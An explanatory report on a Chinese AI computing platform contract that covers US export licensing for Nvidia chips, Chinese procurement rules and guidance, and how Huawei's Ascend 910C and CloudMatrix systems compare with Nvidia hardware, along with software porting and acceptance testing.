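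The clause is also weak evidence of who the customer was. Regulations under the Tendering and Bidding Law, which covers tenders by state-owned companies, treat a demand for a particular place of origin as an unreasonable restriction on bidders. An open ban on imports is therefore slightly more likely to come from a public body than from a state-owned company, though state-owned companies do find ways to favour domestic equipment. If the customer was a public body, China Mobile Guangdong would have been the seller.

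The standard clause doesn't necessarily exclude servers that contain Nvidia chips. Finance ministry rules from 2007 define an imported product as one that comes from outside China's customs territory and enters through customs. Nvidia's main manufacturer, TSMC, makes the company's AI chips in Taiwan, so loose Nvidia chips would clearly count as imported. But if a Chinese factory built a server around those chips, a buyer who looked only at the finished machine could accept it as domestic. To be sure of excluding Nvidia, the buyer would have to apply the clause to the accelerators inside the server or write technical requirements that Nvidia can't meet.

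Requirements for the Ascend 910C and the Lingqu interconnect would have excluded Nvidia whatever the import clause meant. Regulations under both procurement laws forbid buyers from demanding a particular brand, but a buyer can get the same result by asking for compatibility with one maker's software, as China Mobile did with its CANN package.

The lack of a reported Nvidia bid is weak evidence by itself, because TechNode names no losing bidders. Nvidia also would not normally have bid in its own name, since an integrator or server maker would have offered Nvidia's chips as part of a larger system.

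### Which chips the United States allowed

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on export licenses. Until January 2026, it reviewed applications for Nvidia's stronger chips under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them.

President Trump announced a change on 8 December 2025, according to Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The United States would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip from the generation before its latest. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into force on 15 January. BIS would now consider each application on its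 merits if the chip fell below two limits:

- a total processing performance, or TPP, of 21,000
- a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second, which is the rate at which the chip can move data to and from its memory

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 989 trillion operations a second at FP16:

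989 × 16 = about 15,800

The TPP is the same at 8 bits because the chip runs twice as fast at that precision. The Ascend 910C, at 0.78 petaFLOPS, has a TPP of about 12,500. So BIS was willing to consider allowing sales to China of chips with a higher TPP than the chip in the February contract.

The table applies the two limits to five Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds. The A100 and H100 are older than the H200. Nvidia designed the much slower H20 for China, and the B200 belongs to the newer Blackwell generation.

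| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | US position on 9 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | About 2,000 | Within the limits for case-by-case review |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 3,350 | Within the limits for case-by-case review |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Within the limits; the rule names it as an example |
| H20 | About 2,400 | 4,000 | Within the limits, but unlikely to meet the other terms |
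| B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H20 had one of the worst chances of being exported under the new policy, even though it was the weakest chip in the table. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* explains that the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and told Nvidia three months later that it could resume them. But the January rule caps a product's exports to China at half the amount that US customers have received. Nvidia made the H20 for China and had sold few if any in the US, so the cap would allow almost no exports. A seller offering H20s in February would probably have needed a license issued under the 2025 arrangement.

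### The terms of a license

If a chip fell below the limits, an application to export it would be considered, but approval was not guaranteed. The exporter also had to certify that its sales to China would not delay any US customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for the United States. Military users could not have access to the chips, even remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test a sample from every shipment.

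The new policy covered only exports from the United States. BIS kept its presumption of denial for chips shipped from other countries and for transfers between companies inside China. Chips from TSMC's Taiwanese factories therefore had to go to the United States before they could go to China. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, Trump had also said that the US government would take a 25% fee on the sales. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes a parallel rise in US tariffs on chips in the same performance range. The government could use these tariffs to collect its share as the chips passed through the United States.

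Some of these terms would have suited the February project badly if its owner supplies computing to other organizations, as the words "service support platform" suggest. For such a machine, the exporter had to give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China, which a regional platform that takes on new customers every month would struggle to keep up to date. The operator also had to promise not to give AI models trained on the chips to anyone not mentioned in the license, unless BIS agreed.

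A bidder would also have had trouble timing its application to BIS. The application had to describe the final customer's physical security and its checks on its own users, but an integrator doesn't know whether it will win the customer until the panel has scored the bids. It could have applied early, for a sale that might never happen, or promised the chips and hoped that BIS would approve them later. The second option would have been reckless because the contract included penalties for late delivery.

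The dates make an Nvidia bid even less likely. Bidders had to be given at least 20 days, so the tender notice must have appeared by about 20 January, when the US policy was five days old. It probably came out earlier, since the panel also needed time to score the bids, and the customer would have settled its requirements before the notice appeared.

The size of the order would not have been an obstacle. If the platform's true capacity is 160 petaFLOPS, about 162 H200s would provide it. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved shipments of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

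China Mobile's ties to the state would not have automatically ruled out a license either. The Pentagon put the company on its list of alleged Chinese military companies in 2021. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD are on the same list, and together they received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Critics in Washington objected to these approvals, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), which accompanied the license records, singled out those for Alibaba and Tencent.

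### Approvals without deliveries

A US license did not ensure that Nvidia chips reached a Chinese data center. In May 2026, three months after the award, the United States had cleared about ten companies to buy the H200, but none had received any, according to AsiaOne. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

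The Chinese government was part of the reason. It let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, in August, under import licenses granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland. A project in Guangdong that chose Nvidia in February would have waited at least five months for its chips, in line behind two of the country's largest internet companies.

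Sales then grew quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data center products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

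Two days later the United States also tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. Chinese companies had been able to use Nvidia hardware in foreign data centers without importing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. A platform the size of the February one would fall well below it, but renting abroad would still have been a poor option for a customer that wanted its own machine and storage.

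In early December 2026, the H200 policy is formally still in place, but Nvidia ships nothing under it. These later events can't explain a decision made in January or February, but they show that buyers had good reason to distrust the new supply route.

### What Beijing had told buyers

Chinese restrictions on Nvidia are harder to determine than American ones because officials have communicated many of them privately. Most accounts rely on unnamed people who heard or saw the instructions.

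The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publicly announced on 31 July 2025 that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip. In the announcement, it demanded documents from Nvidia but did not forbid anyone to buy the chip.

In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, particularly for government work. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

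The instruction closest to the February project was guidance on data centers that Reuters reported on 5 November 2025, citing two people familiar with it. New projects with any state funding were to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The government did not publish the guidance.

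A platform whose contract was awarded in February 2026 would have counted as a new project, so the 30% threshold hardly matters. Whether the guidance applied depends on where the money came from. A city government or public institution would almost certainly have used state funds. The answer is less clear if China Mobile Guangdong was the customer and paid from its own revenue, because a state-owned company's projects are not necessarily state-funded. A local subsidy could still have brought the project under the guidance. The carriers had also faced separate pressure since 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told them to phase out foreign processors at the core of their networks by 2027.

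Beijing's position on the H200 was shifting in the weeks before the award. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cites a remark by David Sacks, a White House adviser, that China was "rejecting" the chip. In mid-January, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told their agents not to let H200s in. By the end of the month, it reported that Beijing would allow a few large internet companies to buy some. These exceptions went to private companies competing to build AI models, and nothing suggests that a provincial project with a ban on imports could have obtained one.

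Approved-product lists can also steer purchases. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that the industry ministry had added AI chips to a government procurement list for the first time, including products from Huawei and Cambricon. That was early enough to influence the February tender. A 2026 list of nine approved domestic AI chips could have influenced it only if the list came out before China Mobile settled its requirements. Neither list would explain why China Mobile chose Huawei over the other approved makers.

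Restricted Nvidia chips still reach some Chinese buyers, including state research facilities, so neither US nor Chinese controls are complete. But such chips would be difficult to use in a public tender that forbids imports, because losing bidders can see the result and complain.

### Security and dependence

China's internet regulator based its case against the H20 on calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and on its claim that US experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Its announcement included no technical evidence that the H20 contained either feature.

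Nvidia denied the accusation. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that hackers could exploit a hidden control, whoever had put it there. It's hard for an outsider to prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains no hidden function, but the regulator that made the accusation has not publicly shown one.

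The argument about dependence on US policy is stronger because it doesn't assume the chips contain a hidden switch. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 with little warning, then allowed them again. A data center runs for years and needs spare parts, repairs and expansions compatible with the original machines. A customer who bought Nvidia hardware in February 2026 would have been relying on a policy that was a few weeks old, and within ten months Nvidia had stopped shipping.

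Beijing also has an industrial motive. Every order for a Chinese chip helps pay for the next design and gives programmers a reason to adapt their software to it. Officials who want a domestic chip industry may therefore have reason to keep Nvidia out even if they believe its denials.

### What counts as a domestic product

China had no general definition of a domestic product for government purchasing until the State Council, its cabinet, issued one in a notice of September 2025. The standard took effect on 1 January 2026. A product has to be made in China, which means that a factory there turns parts or materials into something new. Putting on a label or repacking a finished machine isn't enough. The standard then adds three further tests, which the finance ministry is to fill in product by product over several years:

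- Components made in China must account for a set share of the total cost of components.
- For some products, the key components must be made in China.
- For some products, the key manufacturing processes must take place in China.

The server declaration from the Guangxi purchase shows that the system was still unfinished in May 2026. Citing the State Council notice, the supplier promised the Guangxi Zhuang Autonomous Region Information Center that the Chinese share of each server's component costs was at least "(the specified proportion)", a placeholder where the number should be. The key components and key processes are also placeholders. One of the servers has the model name A800I A2, which is almost the same as Huawei's Atlas 800I A2, which uses Ascend chips.

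Until the ministry sets those figures for a product, the product only has to pass the made-in-China test. A server that a Chinese factory assembles from foreign chips, including Nvidia GPUs, could pass.

The standard also gives domestic products an advantage without banning the others. When the two compete, the panel reduces the domestic bidder's price by 20% before scoring it. Suppose a bidder offered a domestic system for 155 million yuan, a rival offered a foreign one for 140 million, and price carried 30 points. The panel would treat the domestic price as 124 million:

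155 × 0.8 = 124

The domestic bid would then get the full 30 points, and the foreign bid would get 30 × (124 ÷ 140) = 26.6. Without the reduction, the foreign bid would get 30 and the domestic one 27.1. The new standard can therefore decide a close contest, but it cannot cause an outright exclusion like the one in the February project. That must come from the older rule on imports, unpublished guidance or the customer's own wishes.

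### Where the 910C's parts came from

Huawei designs the Ascend 910C, but some of its most important parts have come from abroad. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, examined several samples. It found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, Bloomberg reported in October 2025. HBM is fast memory that sits beside the processor in the same package. The dies and HBM probably make up most of the chip's cost.

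US rules are meant to prevent Huawei from getting TSMC-made dies or foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. Its dies appear to have reached Huawei through another Chinese company, which ordered them as its own. TSMC stopped supplying that company in 2024. The US banned sales of HBM to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled it. SMIC, the largest chip manufacturer in mainland China, also makes Ascend dies. The chips in the February project could contain dies from either manufacturer, and a few opened samples can't show what share of all 910Cs has foreign parts.

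Under the test that applied in February, servers assembled in a Chinese factory were domestic products wherever their parts came from, even with dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The result could be different under the unfinished tests. If the finance ministry names the processor and its memory as key components of an AI server, a machine like the samples TechInsights opened would fail. Using SMIC's dies would solve the problem for the processor but not for the memory, which would still be Korean.

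A buyer could still reasonably prefer the 910C to an Nvidia chip in order to depend less on the United States. Huawei controls the design and the software, and the US government can't stop it from repairing or supporting machines already running. But Huawei's ability to make more of them has depended on suppliers that the United States can pressure, which weakens the claim that a domestic product frees its buyer from foreign pressure.

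The domestic product standard applies only to purchases under the Government Procurement Law. It would bind a city government or public hospital whose tender began after 1 January 2026, but not China Mobile or another state-owned company spending its own money. If the customer was such a company, it either chose to exclude imports or followed unpublished instructions from Beijing.

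## How the Huawei system works and compares with Nvidia's

The Ascend 910C has about four-fifths of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 and less than a third of the rated speed of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems. Huawei compensates by linking hundreds of 910Cs into one machine, which needs about 2.3 times as much power as a GB200 system to do the same arithmetic. Published figures suggest the 910C can run a large model at about 90% of an H100's speed once specialists have tuned the software. Training is harder, and an untuned program can leave most of the hardware's capacity unused.

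### The parts TechNode listed

TechNode lists the platform's parts without explaining how they work.

The 910C has two identical dies, joined by a short, fast link and packaged with eight stacks of HBM. Each die has 24 cores for multiplying large grids of numbers and 48 for simpler operations, such as adding two lists, according to Zuo and colleagues. Programs usually treat the dies as separate devices with 64 GB of memory each. Some papers therefore seem to count one 910C as two "NPUs" (neural processing units, Huawei's word for accelerators), which doubles the apparent number of chips.

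Lingqu, which Huawei calls UnifiedBus in English, connects chips in different servers almost as closely as chips in the same one. In an ordinary AI cluster, data typically moves at 256 gigabytes a second within a server and 25 between servers, according to Zuo and colleagues. In CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's 384-chip supernode, the speed falls by less than 3% when data leaves the server, and the extra delay is under a microsecond. Each server has eight 910Cs, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. Each switch chip connects to 16 larger switches in separate racks, and each larger switch has a port for all 48 servers. Data can therefore travel between any two servers through a single larger switch, without a bottleneck.

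Yicai Global reports that Lingqu 1.0 links Huawei's Atlas 900 supernodes, which use the 910C. Huawei has since published the specification for version 2.0, which it designed to join more than 10,000 chips, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

TechNode also lists a "Tiangong architecture". This is probably Huawei's name for its server or cabinet design, but Zuo and colleagues don't use it when describing the hardware. TechNode gives only the romanized name, which could stand for 天工 ("heaven's craft") or 天宫 ("heavenly palace", the name of China's space station). It may also be a mistranslation of another name, possibly Qingtian, a network card in the same machines. The original Chinese notice would show which name is correct.

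The OceanStor A800 provides fast storage on solid-state drives, which can retrieve many small pieces of data at once. The Pacific 9550 provides bulk storage on hard disks, which are slower but cheaper per terabyte, and fits up to 120 of them in a chassis about 22 cm high. An operator would typically keep raw data and old copies of models on the disks and move whatever the accelerators will need soon to the faster drives.

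Slow storage leaves expensive chips idle while models load. Zuo and colleagues estimate that loading eight copies of a 671-gigabyte model at once from Huawei's cloud storage would take about 43 minutes. Loading one copy into the supernode's shared memory and distributing it from there would take about five minutes. If the model were already in that memory, it would be ready in about five seconds.

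### What happens to a question

Suppose a user asks the AI model DeepSeek-R1 to summarize a long document. Nobody has published the software setup of the February platform, but in Zuo and colleagues' system the request would go through these steps:

1. The text arrives over the data center's ordinary network, and software cuts it into tokens. If the machine has recently processed the same document, it can reuse the intermediate results it saved.
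2. A group of 16 chips processes the rest of the prompt in large batches and produces the first token of the answer.
3. These chips send their intermediate results over a second network to a group of 160 chips, which writes the rest of the answer one token at a time.
4. In most of the model's layers, a small routine picks 8 of 256 "experts", or separate blocks of parameters, to handle each token. Each die in the writing group holds one expert. The token's data travels over Lingqu to the dies with the chosen experts, in messages of 7.5 kilobytes, and the results come back the same way.
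5. Software turns the finished tokens into text and returns it to the user.

The system uses separate groups of chips to read prompts and write responses because the two tasks put different demands on the hardware. A chip reading a prompt processes thousands of tokens together, so its arithmetic speed sets the limit. A chip writing a response produces only a token or two per conversation at each step and spends much of its time fetching data from memory.

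When the machine had already processed 90% of a prompt, reusing the saved results let it read prompts 2.28 times as fast and cut the wait for the first token by 59%. Fast storage such as the A800 can hold saved results that no longer fit in memory.

If the February platform has about 205 chips, it has room for one writing group and two reading groups.

### The 910C beside Nvidia's chips

The 910C figures in this table come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which draws on the research firm SemiAnalysis. The others are Nvidia's ratings for the server versions of its chips.

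| Chip | FP16 speed (petaFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Maximum power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.78 | 128 | 3.2 | No official figure found |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
| Nvidia H200 | 0.99 | 141 | 4.8 | 700 |

The H20 does only a fifth as much arithmetic as the 910C, but it can write answers faster. Take a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 64 GB. To write one token in a single conversation, the chip has to fetch all 64 GB from memory, so bandwidth sets the maximum speed:

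910C: 3,200 ÷ 64 = 50 tokens a second

H20: 4,000 ÷ 64 = 62 tokens a second

H200: 4,800 ÷ 64 = 75 tokens a second

A busy service handles many conversations at once, so it can fetch each parameter once and use it for all of them. Arithmetic speed then matters more, and the 910C outperforms the H20. The 910C is also better than the H20 for training models or processing long documents. The H200 beats the 910C on every figure in the table that is available for both chips.

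### Why Huawei links so many chips

Huawei relies on supernodes because its individual chips are weaker than Nvidia's best. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes Huawei as a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in linking them. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) gives a larger chip gap, perhaps eight to ten years on some measures.

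Fast links matter most for models with many experts. DeepSeek-R1 has 58 layers of this kind, and each needs one exchange to send tokens to the experts and another to collect the results. With 256 dies taking part, Zuo and colleagues measured 152 microseconds for sending and 149 for collecting. They quote 194 and 360 for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. Over all 58 layers:

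Huawei: 58 × (152 + 149) = about 17 milliseconds

Nvidia H800: 58 × (194 + 360) = about 32 milliseconds

Both systems can hide some of this delay by calculating while data is on its way, but 15 milliseconds is still a large saving for a service with a target of one token every 50 milliseconds. The comparison favours Huawei, though, because the H800s exchanged data over an ordinary network between servers. Nvidia also makes a supernode, the GB200 NVL72, which has 72 chips in a single rack.

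Tom's Hardware compares it with Huawei's machine:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 16-bit speed | 300 petaFLOPS | 180 petaFLOPS | 1.7 |
| Total HBM | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |

Huawei's machine is faster than one Nvidia rack because it has over five times as many chips. Two Nvidia racks would be faster than Huawei's machine, at 360 petaFLOPS, and would use about half as much power, at 290 kilowatts. Nvidia's chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, while the 910C supports nothing below 8 bits. With each system at its lowest precision, one Nvidia rack reaches about 720 petaFLOPS and the Huawei machine about 600.

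The power figures are SemiAnalysis estimates. The current version of Patel and colleagues' article gives a slightly worse power ratio for Huawei, 4.1 instead of 3.9, and 2.5 times the power per operation instead of 2.3. The speed is also uncertain, and *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* (China Research Collective, 2026) gives about 289 petaFLOPS. These differences don't change the overall comparison.

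Electricity is a small part of the cost. It sells for $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions, according to Tom's Hardware. At that price, running the Huawei machine at full power for a year would cost about $274,000, or $156,000 more than doing the same arithmetic on Nvidia's system. That difference is less than 1% of the roughly $20 million that 384 cards would cost at China Mobile's August price. Finding a site with enough power and cooling may be a bigger problem. At the same power per chip, the February platform would need about 300 kilowatts.

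Huawei's design also has many more parts that can break. Nvidia's fast electrical links work over about a metre, according to 陶, so Huawei uses light to connect 16 racks. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical transceivers, the small devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. Suppose each lasts a million hours on average:

1,000,000 ÷ 6,912 = 145 hours

One would then fail about every six days. Nvidia announced a similar optical system for 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production. Patel and colleagues blame its cost, its power use and the unreliability of so many transceivers.

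Nvidia clusters also break down often. 陶 notes that Meta had 419 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 chips. At the same rate per chip, a 384-chip machine would stop about once every five days, and a 205-chip machine about once every ten days.

The February customer couldn't have bought a GB200 system, but the comparison shows what Chinese users give up without Nvidia's best machines.

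### Huawei's speed test

Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 910C chips in a CloudMatrix machine, using 96 to process prompts and 160 to generate answers. Each of the 96 processed 5,655 tokens a second from prompts of 4,096 tokens. The paper's headline figure of 6,688 tokens a second is a projection that assumes work is spread perfectly evenly among the model's experts.

Each chip in the writing group produced 1,943 tokens a second while handling 96 conversations, with 49.4 milliseconds between tokens:

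96 ÷ 0.0494 = 1,943

That gives each user about 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Generating each user's tokens faster greatly reduces the machine's total output. To cut the gap between tokens to 15 milliseconds, the team had to reduce the load to eight conversations per chip, and output fell to 538 tokens a second.

The paper compares these speeds with published results for the H100, which read 6,288 tokens a second and wrote 2,172. The 910C reached about 90% of both speeds. In earlier tests, DeepSeek found that the 910C had roughly 60% of an H100's performance for running models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Better software and the supernode's faster links could account for much of the difference.

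Huawei bases its claim to beat Nvidia on another measure, tokens per second divided by the chip's rated speed. The 910C scores 3.76 for reading, and the H100 scores 3.18. This shows that Huawei's engineers used their hardware well, but a slower chip can score higher because its rating is lower. The measure also leaves out what a customer pays for chips and electricity.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Nobody ran the two systems side by side, and the H100 handled 128 conversations per chip instead of 96. Both writing speeds also rely on a shortcut in which the model guesses an extra token at each step and keeps it if it proves right. The testers assumed that 70% of guesses would succeed, which yields 1.7 tokens per step. On the Huawei machine each step took about 44% longer with guessing, so the net gain was:

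1.7 ÷ 1.44 = 1.18, or 18%

If only 44% of the guesses succeeded, the gain would disappear.

Storing most of the model's numbers as 8-bit integers did little harm to its answers. On 16 standard tests, its scores were within about two percentage points of those from DeepSeek's own online service. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 90.82%, compared with 91.05% for DeepSeek's service.

Huawei had a commercial interest in the paper's results. According to Tom's Hardware, a Huawei scientist said the company published the paper to build confidence in Chinese-developed chips. But the paper is specific enough for another team with the same machine to check it.

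### Ascend 950 and Vera Rubin

Since February, Huawei has moved from the 910C to its successor, the Ascend 950. It planned to start renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that foreign customers gained access on 30 November.

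The new chip's rated 8-bit speed is a third below the 910C's, but it can use 4-bit numbers and 8-bit floating-point numbers, the latter being the format in which DeepSeek publishes many of its models. Huawei can also link many more of the new chips together. The Atlas 950 supernode it exhibited in July had 1,024 chips, and the design allows up to 8,192, according to 陶. Electrical links connect the 64 chips in each cabinet, and optical links connect the cabinets.

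In September Huawei also presented a supernode for its next chip, the Ascend 960 (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). It uses near-packaged optics (NPO), which places the optical parts right beside the processor. This shortens the electrical path and should reduce the power the links need.

Nvidia said in January 2026 that its next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, would reach customers in the second half of the year. Nvidia rates each Rubin chip at 50 petaFLOPS for running models with 4-bit numbers, or 25 times the Ascend 950. One rack of 72 chips would provide 3.6 exaFLOPS, compared with 2 exaFLOPS for the 1,024 chips Huawei exhibited. These are peak ratings and the two companies use different 4-bit formats, but the gap is too wide for the formats to explain. Rubin is also far above the US performance limit for sales to China, so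 Chinese buyers can't expect to get it.

### Moving from CUDA to CANN

Changing from Nvidia to Huawei leaves most of an AI system unchanged. The model's parameters are just numbers, and the training data doesn't depend on the chip. An app that sends questions to a model over the internet needs no changes if the new service accepts the same kind of request. Developers usually write models in PyTorch, a free programming toolkit, and Huawei supplies an adapter that lets PyTorch use its Ascend chips. In simple programs, the developer may only have to load the adapter and change the device name from "cuda" to "npu".

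CANN sits below PyTorch and includes a driver that controls the chip, a runtime that schedules the work, and libraries of ready-made routines for common calculations. It also has a graph engine that analyzes the whole model and combines steps where possible.

Code written specifically for Nvidia chips is difficult to move to Ascend. Fast AI programs depend on kernels, small routines that run directly on the accelerator. A CUDA kernel divides a calculation among thousands of threads, and the hardware manages much of the scheduling. On an Ascend chip, the programmer has to plan more of the work by hand, including when each block of data moves into the small memory beside the cores. Programmers therefore have to redesign CUDA kernels for Ascend, and a new model often comes with several new kernels. Models in 8-bit floating-point format also need conversion, because the 910C supports only whole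 numbers at 8 bits.

A missing routine is the easiest failure to spot because it usually stops the program with an error, whereas slowness is harder to notice when the program still runs correctly. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes this kind of slowness in the training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. One training step launched 206,503 separate kernels, including 40,063 that only converted numbers from one format to another. The chips spent much of their time moving data to and from memory between these small jobs. Combining one chain of operations into a single kernel made that part run almost nine times as fast.

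Wrong answers are the most dangerous failure. A replacement kernel may round numbers differently, and small errors can build up over many layers until a training run fails or the model gets slightly worse without anyone noticing. A team changing chips should run the same inputs on both systems and compare the results.

Huawei made CANN open source in late 2025, so outsiders can find and fix some of these problems. 陶 reports more than 3,500 active developers a month. CUDA has had millions of registered developers for years, and a programmer who hits a problem can usually find someone who has already solved it.

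### Training on Ascend chips

Ascend's worst public result came in August 2025, when DeepSeek was reported to have failed to complete a single successful training run for its planned R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. Tom's Hardware lists the reported causes as unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in CANN. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend to run finished models. It is unclear whether the failed attempts used a supernode, which is meant to fix the slow links.

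Huawei's own teams had done better. In 2025 the company reported that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend processors. But Huawei knows its chips better than any customer does, so this doesn't show that others could do the same.

DeepSeek designed its V4 models, released in April 2026, to run on Ascend. It is not known how much of their training used Huawei chips (Quartz, 2026). DeepSeek also warned that it would have limited capacity to serve V4 until Ascend 950 supernodes shipped in large numbers (Chow and Chen, *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*).

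Later in 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a group including Huawei and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training adjusts a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, for instance to follow instructions or solve a certain kind of problem. The group updated all 1.6 trillion parameters, which takes far more memory than training only a small added layer. Tom's Hardware complained that the announcement gave no measure of efficiency.

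*SLAI T-Rex*, which the institute published in July and which probably describes the same project, supplies one. With a publicly available setup, only 11.67% of the chips' rated arithmetic went into useful calculations for the model. Before tuning, communication took 52% of the processing time. The team divided the model among the chips differently, moved some data to the ordinary processors' memory and rewrote slow kernels, in part with an AI agent. These changes raised the useful share to 34.22%, so a job that would have taken 30 days with the original setup would take about ten.

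By comparison, Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained the largest Llama 3.1 on H100s. That model doesn't use experts, which makes it easier to run efficiently, so 34% on the 910C is a good result. But a customer without a team of specialists might get closer to the starting point of about 12%.

The training also raised the model's average score on problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, from 70.16% to 77.33%.

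There is less evidence on reliability. In the institute's published stability test, a smaller model, V4-Flash, completed 800 training steps on 128 "NPUs" without a numerical failure. The team had eight servers, so if each held eight 910Cs, the 128 NPUs were probably 64 chips with two dies each. The run covered at most 840 million tokens, while DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion to pre-train V4-Pro, about 38,000 times as many. A fault that occurs once a month could easily not appear in such a short test.

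DeepSeek seems willing to try again. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he aims to train the company's models on Huawei chips, Digitimes reported in September 2026.

### Tests a buyer should run

A buyer can protect itself by making the last payment depend on performance, much as the Pudong contract ties its last payment to a final inspection. An inspector who only counts chips and adds up their ratings would miss most of the problems described above.

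The speed test should use the buyer's own models, a realistic mix of short and long prompts, and a maximum delay. The delay limit matters because the output of the chips tested by Zuo and colleagues fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens a second when users needed faster responses. A run of several days would reveal slowdowns from heat or memory problems that a one-hour demonstration can miss. The buyer's own staff should operate the machine with the software the supplier will leave behind. If the platform is for training, they should measure how much of the chips' rated computing speed the training uses and check that the model learns as well as it did on the old system.

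Measuring the failure rate takes longer. The buyer should run a large job across all the chips and record every interruption, its cause and the time until work resumes. Even a perfect result needs careful reading. If a machine runs for 30 days without failing, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, at:

3 ÷ 30 = 0.1 failures a day

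The machine could therefore still fail once every ten days on average. A contract that requires fewer failures needs a longer test or a warranty that pays for lost time.

For energy, the buyer should divide the electricity used by the work done, and include the switches, storage and cooling. A rough target can come from the published figures. CloudMatrix 384 draws an estimated 1,456 watts per chip, including its share of the network. At 1,943 tokens a second:

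1,456 ÷ 1,943 = 0.75 joules per token, or about 0.21 kilowatt-hours per million tokens

At 538 tokens a second and the same power, a million tokens would use about 0.75 kilowatt-hours. The buyer should therefore measure energy use during the speed test, with the same prompts and maximum delay.

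## What China's state telecom carriers buy

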